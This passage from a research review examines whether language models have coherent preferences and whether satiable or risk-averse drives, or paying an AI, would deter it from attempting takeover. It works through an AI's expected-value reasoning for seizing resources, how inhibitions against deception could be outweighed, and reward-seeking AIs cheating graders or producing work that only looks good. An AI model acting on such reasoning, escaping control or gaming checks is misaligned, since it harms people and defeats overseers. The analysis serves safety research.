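The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% if each pairwise choice were a coin toss. Larger models also valued a gamble at closer to the average value of its possible outcomes, as expected-utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option over 60% of the time. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. That is some evidence against nostalgebraist's picture, though the models only stated these preferences and didn't have to act on them.

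Critics object mainly to how the paper interprets its scales. It reports, for instance, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The question asked models to compare two "observations about the state of the world", and it was unclear whether choosing one meant the other wouldn't happen. When one critic reworded it, GPT-4o and its smaller version showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. Mazeika and his colleagues had intended models to compare each outcome with an assumed baseline. Either way, a model can rank outcomes consistently under one wording and differently under another, and a test with a fixed wording won't detect this context dependence.

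*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found the same combination in choices between investments. The models' preferences rarely formed cycles, and transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to 1.000. But adding a third option that was strictly worse than one of the original two systematically changed how models chose between those two.

### Preferences that don't motivate

A model may rank outcomes consistently without having a drive to bring them about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the ranking procedure with seven models and found that a single scale predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won, sometimes one the model had ranked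 high and sometimes one it had ranked low.

Promising the models a high-ranked outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of their work. AI judges that couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of comparisons, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6%). Urging the models to do well produced the better work 76.8% of the time, so the judges could recognise extra effort. The models did worse work for harmful causes, which developers had probably trained them to avoid. That work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no cause attached.

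The models' own rankings, by contrast, didn't influence how well they worked. So the growing consistency that Mazeika and colleagues measured may reflect how models answer questions about outcomes, and may not show that the drives behind their behaviour have merged. But the evidence covers only writing tasks, and the models may have doubted that any sponsor existed.

### One ranking or several?

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) question whether a model has a single ranking at all. They asked seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete to save a male executive, the executive to save an old woman, and the old woman to save the athlete. In nearly all cases,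 random noise around one ranking couldn't explain the inconsistencies.

A mixture of rankings can explain them. Suppose a model uses the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. Every ranking is consistent, yet overall A beats B two thirds of the time, B beats C two thirds of the time, and so does C against A. Chawla and colleagues estimated the effective number of rankings as

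exp(−Σ π ln π)

where π is the share of choices that come from each ranking. On the car dilemmas, the number ran from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.57 for people.

This fits the idea that several value systems can survive side by side in one network, but the rankings need not come from values. OLMo 3 7B had 4.86 effective rankings of cities by population, even though that question has one right answer. Conflicting knowledge or rules of thumb could produce that result, and they may contribute to the moral rankings too. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings.

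Their statistical test is also stricter than a search for cycles. It assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as either of those happens. This holds if every outcome has the same variance, but Mazeika and colleagues allow the variances to differ. Suppose A, B and C have mean values of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. A then beats B 92% of the time but beats C only 65% of the time, which breaks the rule without creating a cycle. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a looser standard, which requires only that a model's choices match one ranking at least half the time on every pair. The choices in this example would meet that standard, but the cycle involving the athlete would not.

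The choice of items may account for much of the remaining disagreement. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 varied ones will mostly be far apart in value, while fifty similar people or jokes include many near-ties. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) points out that human preference cycles also concentrate among options of nearly equal value.

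Their own experiment tested amounts of money rather than the order of preferences. If a traveller would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both cost the same, the price of the first should have to rise by $50 before she is indifferent. Six models estimated what a person described in the prompt would pay for each option and what price change would make her indifferent, and the two sets of answers persistently disagreed. This is little evidence about the models' own drives, but an assistant that traded on such valuations could lose its user's money much as the tenant lost hers.

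### Mistakes without a direction

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. This ratio is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

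The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Mistakes were less consistent on questions that took more reasoning. When a model answered the same science question repeatedly, its longer answers were also less consistent than its shorter ones, though about equally accurate. The researchers predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

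Longer reasoning may be a symptom of incoherence, since a model may write more when its reasoning has gone wrong. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model tested except Sonnet 4. Larger Qwen3 models' mistakes were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM, objects that error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, reveals little about whether a system pursues a goal. A system that is almost never wrong can still score close to 1. Suppose a coding model fails each test with probability *p*, and a failure counts as an error of 1. The expected squared error is *p*, of which *p*² is bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance, so error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. Reducing failures from 40% to 10% raises it from 0.6 to 0.9,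 even though the model is more reliable. This effect can't explain the result for long reasoning, because harder questions cause more failures, which would lower error-incoherence.

*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave the conclusion open. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that using one number hides failures with different causes and remedies. In a reply to RobertM, the hot mess paper's team conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence.

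Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers, and they believe that training had not meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. They acknowledge this limitation, which is the most important one for learned proxy drives. Where training has done so, they worry that the resulting error would come to dominate as models become more capable and their other errors shrink. Proxy drives arise in exactly those cases, so the paper gives little reason to expect them to give way to random error.

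### Two kinds of consistency

*Utility Engineering* compares a model's choices across different pairs of outcomes, while *The Hot Mess of AI* compares repeated answers to the same question. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a tenant choosing between flats always picks B over A, C over B and A over C. If C is the best flat and A the worst, her only mistake is choosing A over C. She makes it every time, so her error-incoherence is zero even though her preferences form a cycle. A chess player who cares only about winning has consistent preferences, but may blunder differently in every game and have an error-incoherence close to 1.

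Preferences could therefore become more consistent with scale while the remaining errors become more scattered. Neither measure shows how many drives a system has. A comment below RobertM's post distinguishes how well a system's parts work together, relative to how well they could, from how much the system can organise towards a task. Google can do far more than when it had fewer than ten employees, but its parts are probably less well coordinated. An AI could likewise get better at every project it takes on while the motives behind those projects remain loosely connected.

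### One scale, many goods

Suppose the tenant does merge her two drives. She can end the cycle by fixing a rate at which she exchanges money for space. If each square metre is worth 10 a month to her, the value of a flat is

10 × size − rent

which is −500 for A, −480 for B and −460 for C. She now prefers C to B and B to A, and the landlord can't lead her round in circles. At a rate of 7 the values are −650, −660 and −670, so she prefers A, again without a cycle.

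Merging removes the inconsistency and can leave both drives with some weight. At a rate of 10, she still cares about money and would choose A over C if A's rent fell below 960. The scales that Mazeika and colleagues fitted also combine many goods. The value of quantities such as lives saved in a given country often followed a logarithmic curve, so each good had its own diminishing returns. A model whose choices fit one scale can therefore have many competing concerns.

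But consistency doesn't determine the rate, because a rate of zero would also end the cycle and leave the tenant with no interest in space. Whether a drive keeps its weight depends on how the drives merge, and one that can't plan or bargain may lose most of its influence.

Merging can also remove a limit on a drive without changing the drive's weight. Before the tenant fixed a rate, she would never have paid 300 a month more than the rent of A, however large the other flat was. At a rate of 10 per m², she would choose a flat of 90 m² at 1,300, which has a value of −400. The context that used to override her desire for space no longer does. Similarly, an AI that refused to deceive people in certain settings, whatever it stood to gain, might come to treat deception as a drawback that a large enough gain could outweigh.

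## Would satiable drives restrain a highly capable optimiser?

Even if an AI weighs all its drives on one scale, many of them may level off. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this would probably not restrain a very capable system. Some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

### One drive that never levels off

An AI with many drives can't be satisfied as a whole if even one of them is open-ended. The same is true of people. The want for oxygen can be satisfied, since a diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone keeps stockpiling oxygen at home. The wish to improve the world is open-ended, because most people who could easily do more good would want to. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that someone with both wants always has a use for more resources.

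Suppose an AI divides R units of resources between a satiable drive, which gets *x*, and an open-ended one, which gets *y*. The total value of the result is

V = 100(1 − e^(−x)) + 0.01y, where x + y = R

The first unit spent on the satiable drive adds about 63, while each unit spent on the open-ended drive adds 0.01. The AI therefore puts everything into the satiable drive until another unit there adds only 0.01. This happens when 100e^(−x) = 0.01, so *x* = ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2.

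That amount is the same for any R above 9.2. With ten units, the AI spends 92% of them on the satiable drive, and an observer would think it cared about little else. With 1,000 units, it spends less than 1% on that drive, and the other 991 go to the drive that received only 8% before. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right about how such a system would use a large surplus.

### What the AI would risk

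It is a separate question what the AI would risk to get 1,000 units. Ten units give it a value of about 100, and 1,000 units give it about 110. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, seizing the larger amount pays only when the chance of success *p* satisfies

p × 109.9 > 100

which means *p* must be above 91%. The satiable drive restrains the AI here because it is what the AI stands to lose. The restraint holds while success is doubtful and lapses when success is nearly sure.

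The threshold also depends on how much the AI loses if it fails. If the developers would respond to a failed attempt so mildly that the AI kept a value of 90, it would try whenever its chance of success was above about 50%. An AI that starts with only a tenth of a unit has a value of 9.5 and would accept a 9% chance of success, because it has little to lose.

The size of the prize and the shape of the open-ended drive matter even more. The table gives the lowest chance of success that makes an attempt worthwhile for an AI that starts with ten units and ends up with zero if it fails.

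| Resources after success | Open-ended drive worth 0.01*y* | Open-ended drive worth ln(1 + *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 million | 1% | 89% |
| 1 trillion | 0.000001% | 79% |

Both drives are open-ended, and the logarithmic one starts with a hundred times the weight. But the straight-line drive makes the AI gamble on almost any chance of a large enough prize, while the logarithmic one leaves it cautious even when a trillion units are at stake. The argument from open-endedness applies equally to both, so it can't account for this difference. *Utility Engineering* often found logarithmic curves in language models' stated preferences, which is mildly encouraging, although models may not act on their stated preferences.

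The idea of using this caution for safety is old. Salamon and Shulman discussed it in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They imagined an AI with an 80% chance of taking over the universe if it tried to escape. Its developers would shut it down if it failed and reward it if it cooperated.

An AI might want copies of some genome, up to a maximum of *n*. If *n* is small, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of all of it, because a trillionth is already enough. If *n* is about as many copies as the universe can hold, it prefers the 10% chance. If *n* is far larger than that, the AI may stake everything on a minute chance that unknown physics gives access to vastly more resources. This could make it cautious again about gambling for a larger share of the universe,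 because a larger share would not improve its physics experiments in proportion.

### Certainty and time

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI with one simple, satiable aim might never stop, because it could always make its success more certain. An AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could keep checking the colour and build defences to stop anyone from ever painting the car blue.

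However, extra certainty is worth little to an AI that is already confident. Suppose the red car is worth 100 to it and it is 99.9% sure of keeping the car red. Complete certainty would add only 0.1. The AI would take that extra certainty if there were no downside, but if it had to attempt a takeover and would lose the car if it failed, the takeover would have to be more than 99.9% likely to succeed. An AI that mistrusts its developers would accept a riskier takeover. If it sees a 20% chance that they will repaint the car, it would prefer a takeover with more than an 80% chance of success.

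In an online discussion in 2026, Jemal Young objected that the idea of a system becoming a maximiser to reduce its uncertainty had no empirical support so far, and that models trained to be helpful do stop. The Hugging Face incident partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, since the agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. But the agents thought they would probably fail otherwise, which is different from trying to add a fraction of a per cent to an already high chance of success.

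An AI might also want to keep what it has until the end of time. It could then use any amount of matter to build defences against aliens who might arrive millions of years from now. This is a stronger argument, because a drive can level off in quantity and still be open-ended in time. Suppose the AI values every year that the car is red equally, and each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that the car permanently stops being red. The AI can expect about a million red years, and cutting the risk to one in a billion would give it a thousand times as many.

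If the AI instead values each year 10% less than the one before, the entire future is worth about as much as ten years at full value. Removing the one-in-a-million risk then adds less than a thousandth of one per cent to that value. Carlsmith grants that companies will want AIs that pursue results over several years, but he sees no clear commercial reason to build ones that care about the entire future. But a goal such as solving a problem has no natural deadline, and training may not give it one.

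### Lazy agents and tireless servants

Laziness might not stop an AI from taking over, because a lazy AI could create a hard-working one to act for it. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a very lazy person who could create a hard-working servant. Someone who hates work has an obvious reason to create the servant, and someone who merely stops when the job is done may find that as easy as doing the job. They add in *Can we just make it lazy?* that a lazy AI wouldn't mind curing its own laziness if that took little effort.

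Laziness also limits how much effort an agent makes rather than how much it achieves. Yudkowsky and Soares ask people who say they have no large ambitions whether they would consider wiping out malaria if a friendly genie made it easy. A more capable agent can change more with the same small effort.

Stuart Armstrong gave a more formal argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A satisficer is content with any option that reaches a set level of expected value, whereas a maximiser looks for the best option. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, for example, is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. Armstrong observes that for any measure of value U,

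E(U if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U if a satisficer of U exists)

where E stands for expected value. A satisficer that can rewrite itself may therefore find that becoming a maximiser is the easiest way to reach its target.

A reader's comment describes a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she can turn them down and get ten instead. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, below her target. As a maximiser, she would hold out for ten, which raises her expected total to nine, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser before the coin lands.

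But the inequality shows only that a satisficer can accept becoming a maximiser, not that it prefers to. If its present methods already reach the target, it has no reason to prefer either option. Arbital's *Reflective stability* similarly describes a satisficer as approving of building another satisficer, but possibly also of building a maximiser. This is still dangerous in a system that makes many such choices, because a single wrong choice may be enough to cause harm.

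Other commenters suggested capping the number of paperclips that count, rather than their expected value. A one-in-10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of ten, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept it. An agent that counts no more than nine paperclips would much rather make nine. However, this agent still maximises the expected number of paperclips, counting up to nine. A 90% chance of ten paperclips is worth only 8.1 to it, so it keeps trying to improve its chances, as the car painter does.

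Armstrong later described an exception. In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), the agent's goal is to keep its expected value within a range, so it has no reason to turn into a maximiser that would overshoot. *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* acknowledges that this agent is somewhat odd, because it may prefer not to know things. For example, if its range is eight to nine paperclips, it would accept a coin toss between zero and 17, which averages 8.5. But neither result is in the range, so it may prefer not to learn how the coin landed. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* develops related agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. However, setting a target doesn't by itself limit the side effects of reaching it.

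An AI with satiable drives that built a tireless AI to work for it would also have to keep that AI under control. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) reports an argument by Salib that an AI may avoid improving itself because it can't control the goals of its improved successor. The same worry would apply to building a tireless AI, but it would restrain the satiable AI only until it learned to build successors it could trust.

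Yudkowsky and Soares consider all these examples simplifications of a deeper reason. They think pushing hard towards a result is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing only a little and never building anything that pushes harder. Developers could penalise excessive effort in training, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the result to be a "surface patch" that would fail in a superintelligence. They call this a recurring lesson of research on the problem, but they don't cite particular results on that page, and the prediction concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

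### People in the way

An AI with satiable drives could still destroy people as a side effect of pursuing its goals. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would still start on Earth, and the simplest way to reach the others would be to use up Earth's resources. It might also regard people as a threat, because they could build a rival superintelligence. The availability of resources elsewhere in space would not require it to give up Earth's.

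Some writers compare humanity's position with that of chimpanzees, which are endangered even though many people try to protect them, because people also want land and wood. The analogy is closest for a world with many AIs, where those that care about people might not be able to stop those that don't. A single AI that cared about people could consider their welfare in every decision, so the same result would occur only if its concern were weak or mistaken.

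The earlier example shows how weak an AI's concern for people could be and still restrain it. Suppose the AI controls 1,000 units and people need ten of them. Taking those ten would add only 0.1 to its total value, a thousandth of the most its satiable drive can contribute. If people's survival were worth more than 0.1 to the AI, it would leave them the ten units. But if the AI had no concern for people, even 0.1 would be reason enough to take them. Such an AI would gain nothing by taking the units if it were completely satisfied, but it would also have no reason to avoid destroying them by accident.

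The AI could lose more from the threat of a rival than from giving up the resources. If leaving people free meant a 1% chance of losing everything, the expected loss would be about 1.1, eleven times the value of the ten units. The AI's concern for people would then have to be worth more than about 1.2 to outweigh both losses. The AI might instead take away people's ability to build a rival and kill no one, but people would still lose control of their future.

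A small concern for people can therefore outweigh a weak open-ended drive. The strength of concern needed rises in proportion to that drive's weight. With a weight of 1 instead of 0.01, the same ten units would be worth 10 instead of 0.1. The concern must also be for something close to what people need. An AI that wanted examples of human beings to exist could be satisfied with a few captives, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that wanted to keep humanity around would probably still be bad for us.

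### Is an open-ended drive likely?

The argument that one open-ended drive is enough is strongest if an AI has many unrelated drives. If each had an independent 1% chance of being open-ended, at least one would be open-ended in about 10% of systems with ten drives, but in 99% of systems with 500. Carlsmith questions whether AIs will have so many. An AI might, for example, care only about its own strange version of reward. Drives that come from the same training would tend to share their limits, so 500 of them might provide far fewer than 500 independent chances of an open-ended one.

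But the chance that each drive has no upper limit could be much higher than 1%, because this could be true of any drive whose object was always scarce in training, as it was of the drive for keys in Keys and Chests.

*What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, the 2026 question that Young was discussing, proposes other routes to such goals. Developers might train models on tasks with no end, or reward them for a running total without penalising the time taken. Training might also produce a system that internally pursues an open-ended goal because that goal works well on limited tasks, though this is described there as very unlikely. Young accepts that a task such as maximising user engagement has no natural stopping point.

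Many arguments about AI risk concern goals in general, but Bales and colleagues point out that the risk depends on which goals future systems will actually have, and that human intentions, training data and technical limits will constrain these. On present evidence, some learned drives will plausibly have no ceiling. It is much less clear how much weight they would carry, and this weight can decide the outcome if the drive is logarithmic or the system has a moderate concern for people.

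### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares go too far in concluding that an AI with an open-ended drive will attempt a takeover. That conclusion holds only if takeover has almost no downside for the AI, so that any benefit is enough to motivate it.

He separates four parts of an AI's decision whether to go rogue. Satisfaction is how content the AI is with its best option other than going rogue, and ambition is how much it wants the power it could seize. Failure aversion is how much it dislikes the results of a failed attempt. Inhibition is how averse it is to the actions a successful attempt would require, such as lying or breaking the law.

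Inhibition matters because it can restrain the AI even when success is certain. In the example with 1,000 units, a successful takeover adds about 10 to the AI's total value, so an aversion to the necessary actions would stop it if that aversion outweighed 10. But if the takeover yielded a million units and the open-ended drive were linear, the gain would be about 10,000, and the same aversion would be far too small. With the logarithmic drive, the gain from a million units would be only about 12.

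Developers might try to make an aversion absolute, so that no gain could outweigh it. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad idea, because an AI with an absolute prohibition on lying could become obsessed with reducing the chance that anything it said would count as a lie. He prefers a finite aversion, strong enough to outweigh the temptation but weak enough to leave the AI useful.

A capable AI may find a route that its inhibitions don't cover, as with the policy whose concept of honesty differed slightly from ours. Suppose an inhibition has a 95% chance of covering any given route, and the gaps are independent. The chance that it covers every route is then 86% for three routes, but less than 1% for a hundred. Restricting what an AI can do therefore helps its motives restrain it, because they have fewer routes to cover.

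For this reason, Carlsmith focuses on AIs of intermediate capability, which could do valuable safety research but could not easily take over. Such an AI needs to reject dangerous options in the situations it actually meets, but it need not want the same future as people do. He thinks an AI with fairly strange motives might still reject those options. He compares such AIs to image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no human would make but still recognise most new pictures of cats.

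This doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction about superintelligence. Carlsmith agrees that it "seems extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to reject power. If developers have to do it, he wants them to move quickly to a safer arrangement. His argument depends on a period in which AIs are capable enough to help but still have good reason to doubt that a takeover would succeed.

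### Paying an AI to be content

Redwood Research proposes using that period to satisfy any unintended preferences that require few resources. The proposal is modelled on human hunger, which is not a noble motive but is compatible with being a good person. Most stable societies try to ensure that people can eat without having to steal. Similarly, an AI that wants a high score from an automatic grader could get one using almost no resources, and would have less reason to cheat for it.

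A hungry dog may work harder for a trainer who controls the food, but it becomes less reliable when the trainer can't see it or when there is a spilled bag of food nearby. Redwood Research expects the same problem with AIs that do safety research. People can't easily check that work, so an AI with a strong drive to score well may produce research that only looks good.

The developers use the gamble described at the start of this report to find a suitable payment, such as a reward or a sum of money. They repeat the test on different kinds of task, because the necessary payment may vary between them. Once the AI is deployed, they pay it after every task unless they catch it undermining their control, and they can add a small bonus for good work. Some payments need not affect the deployed AI. For example, if the AI wants developers to compute a training update with a high reward, they can do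 so on a copy that they never deploy.

In the earlier notation, an AI with a tenth of a unit would attempt a takeover if its chance of success exceeded 9%. Giving it ten units would raise that threshold to 91%. This small transfer would greatly improve safety, provided that the AI's strongest drives are satiable.

The trial with Claude Opus 4.6 was too flawed to show whether the procedure works. The researcher asked the model to explain how the Stamp Act contributed to the American Revolution. The model could also choose between a guaranteed $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for good work, and a 90% chance of getting whatever inexpensive thing it wanted most. In the one sample where the model chose, the gamble's budget was also $50, so the guaranteed donation was at least as good. The choice therefore didn't show how the model valued a gamble.

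The model had also read a draft of the proposal and denied having the kind of hidden preferences it describes. The denial may be true, or the model may have seen such preferences as shameful. A summary of its reasoning included a denial that it was secretly seeking reward. Redwood Research thinks this suggests the model expected developers to disapprove.

In theory, if all its unintended preferences are cheap to satisfy, an AI on this scheme will not attempt a takeover while

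chance of success < 0.99 × confidence that the developers will keep paying

The limit is about 89% if the AI is 90% confident of continued payment, and just under 50% if it is 50% confident.

Redwood Research gives three reasons why offering to satisfy an AI's satiable drives might not restrain it. The AI may have other unintended preferences that are expensive to satisfy. It may be very confident that it would succeed in acting against the developers, perhaps wrongly, since current models often attempt tasks too ambitious for them. Or it may not believe that the developers will pay. Developers control almost everything an AI sees, so it has good reason to wonder whether they planted its memories of past payments.

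Satisfying an AI's desire for reward could also make it less useful. If that desire kept it working after code had failed a test ten times, a satisfied AI might give up earlier. Developers could train it to try hard again, but this might restore the desire. Redwood Research suggests measuring the loss of usefulness before using the scheme widely. It also says that the scheme would stop working once AIs became vastly more powerful than people.

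### Making an AI cautious

Instead of finding out what an AI wants, developers could try to make it cautious about resources whatever it wants. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill develop this proposal in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They recommend training AIs to approximate the function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

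where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. The function has the same shape as the satiable drive in the earlier example. But it applies to resources in general, so it is meant to cover everything the AI might use them for.

With α at 0.01, no amount of wealth is worth more than 1. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success is therefore worth at most 0.5. Suppose the AI gives the developers only a 51% chance of keeping their promise to pay it *x* dollars. Cooperation is better when

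0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

and $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year, this comes to about ten cents a day. Greater trust reduces the price further. An AI that was 90% sure of payment would need only about $81.

α doesn't have to be exactly right. If it is ten thousand times smaller, the payment rises to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be worth paying for a very capable AI. But if α is too large, the AI may prefer a nearly certain theft of $10 to a less certain payment of $394.

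This AI avoids the satisficer's instability because it is an expected-utility maximiser. Its preferences contain no cycles that someone could exploit, and if it rejects a gamble once, it also rejects a long series of independent gambles of the same kind. It would hand its work to a harder-working agent only if the result improved its chance of having enough, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's lazy agent might do so without caring what followed.

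An AI with satiable drives will still take over if a takeover is the surest way to have enough. Forethought accepts that no payment can deter an AI that thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than the developers are to pay. Salamon and Shulman had identified the same limit. Trade is possible in a middle range, where an AI is strong enough to matter but thinks the developers are more likely to keep a promise than a rebellion is to succeed.

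Caution can also cause problems. An AI that cared only about human welfare and was very averse to bad outcomes might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people because it carried a tiny risk of a hellish future. Forethought says such an AI might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. It therefore advises against combining such caution with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

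A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that if payment keeps weaker AIs from rebelling, the first rebellion might come from an AI that nobody could stop. Forethought replied that a paid AI could reveal its misalignment, which would give people a warning similar to a weaker AI's rebellion, but without the damage. This works only if the AI trusts the developers enough to accept the deal and people act on what it tells them.

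### Small gambles and large ones

Developers can't safely test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to take over, so they have to train its caution on small gambles and hope it extends to very large ones. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. It reports early experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes.

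*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also found that training could make language models risk-averse in situations unlike those they were trained on. The amount of training text had by far the largest effect. The models came from two families and had 9 to 31 billion parameters, so larger systems might respond differently. The paper leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for developers to use them to buy the models' cooperation.

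Some current models are slightly risk-averse. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models would give up to avoid a gamble. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to roughly 15% at $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5 it rose from 10% to 24%, and for GPT-5.6 Sol from zero to about 8%. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

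Caution at high stakes is encouraging, but this amount is far too small for Forethought's purpose. A 15% reduction would value a gamble with an average payoff of $10 million at about $8.5 million, whereas an AI with α at 0.01 would exchange a 50% chance of $20 million for $69. The results also show why tests at a single scale can mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol looked risk-neutral at $10 and cautious at $10 million, and such tests don't rule out a change in the other direction at stakes beyond those tested.
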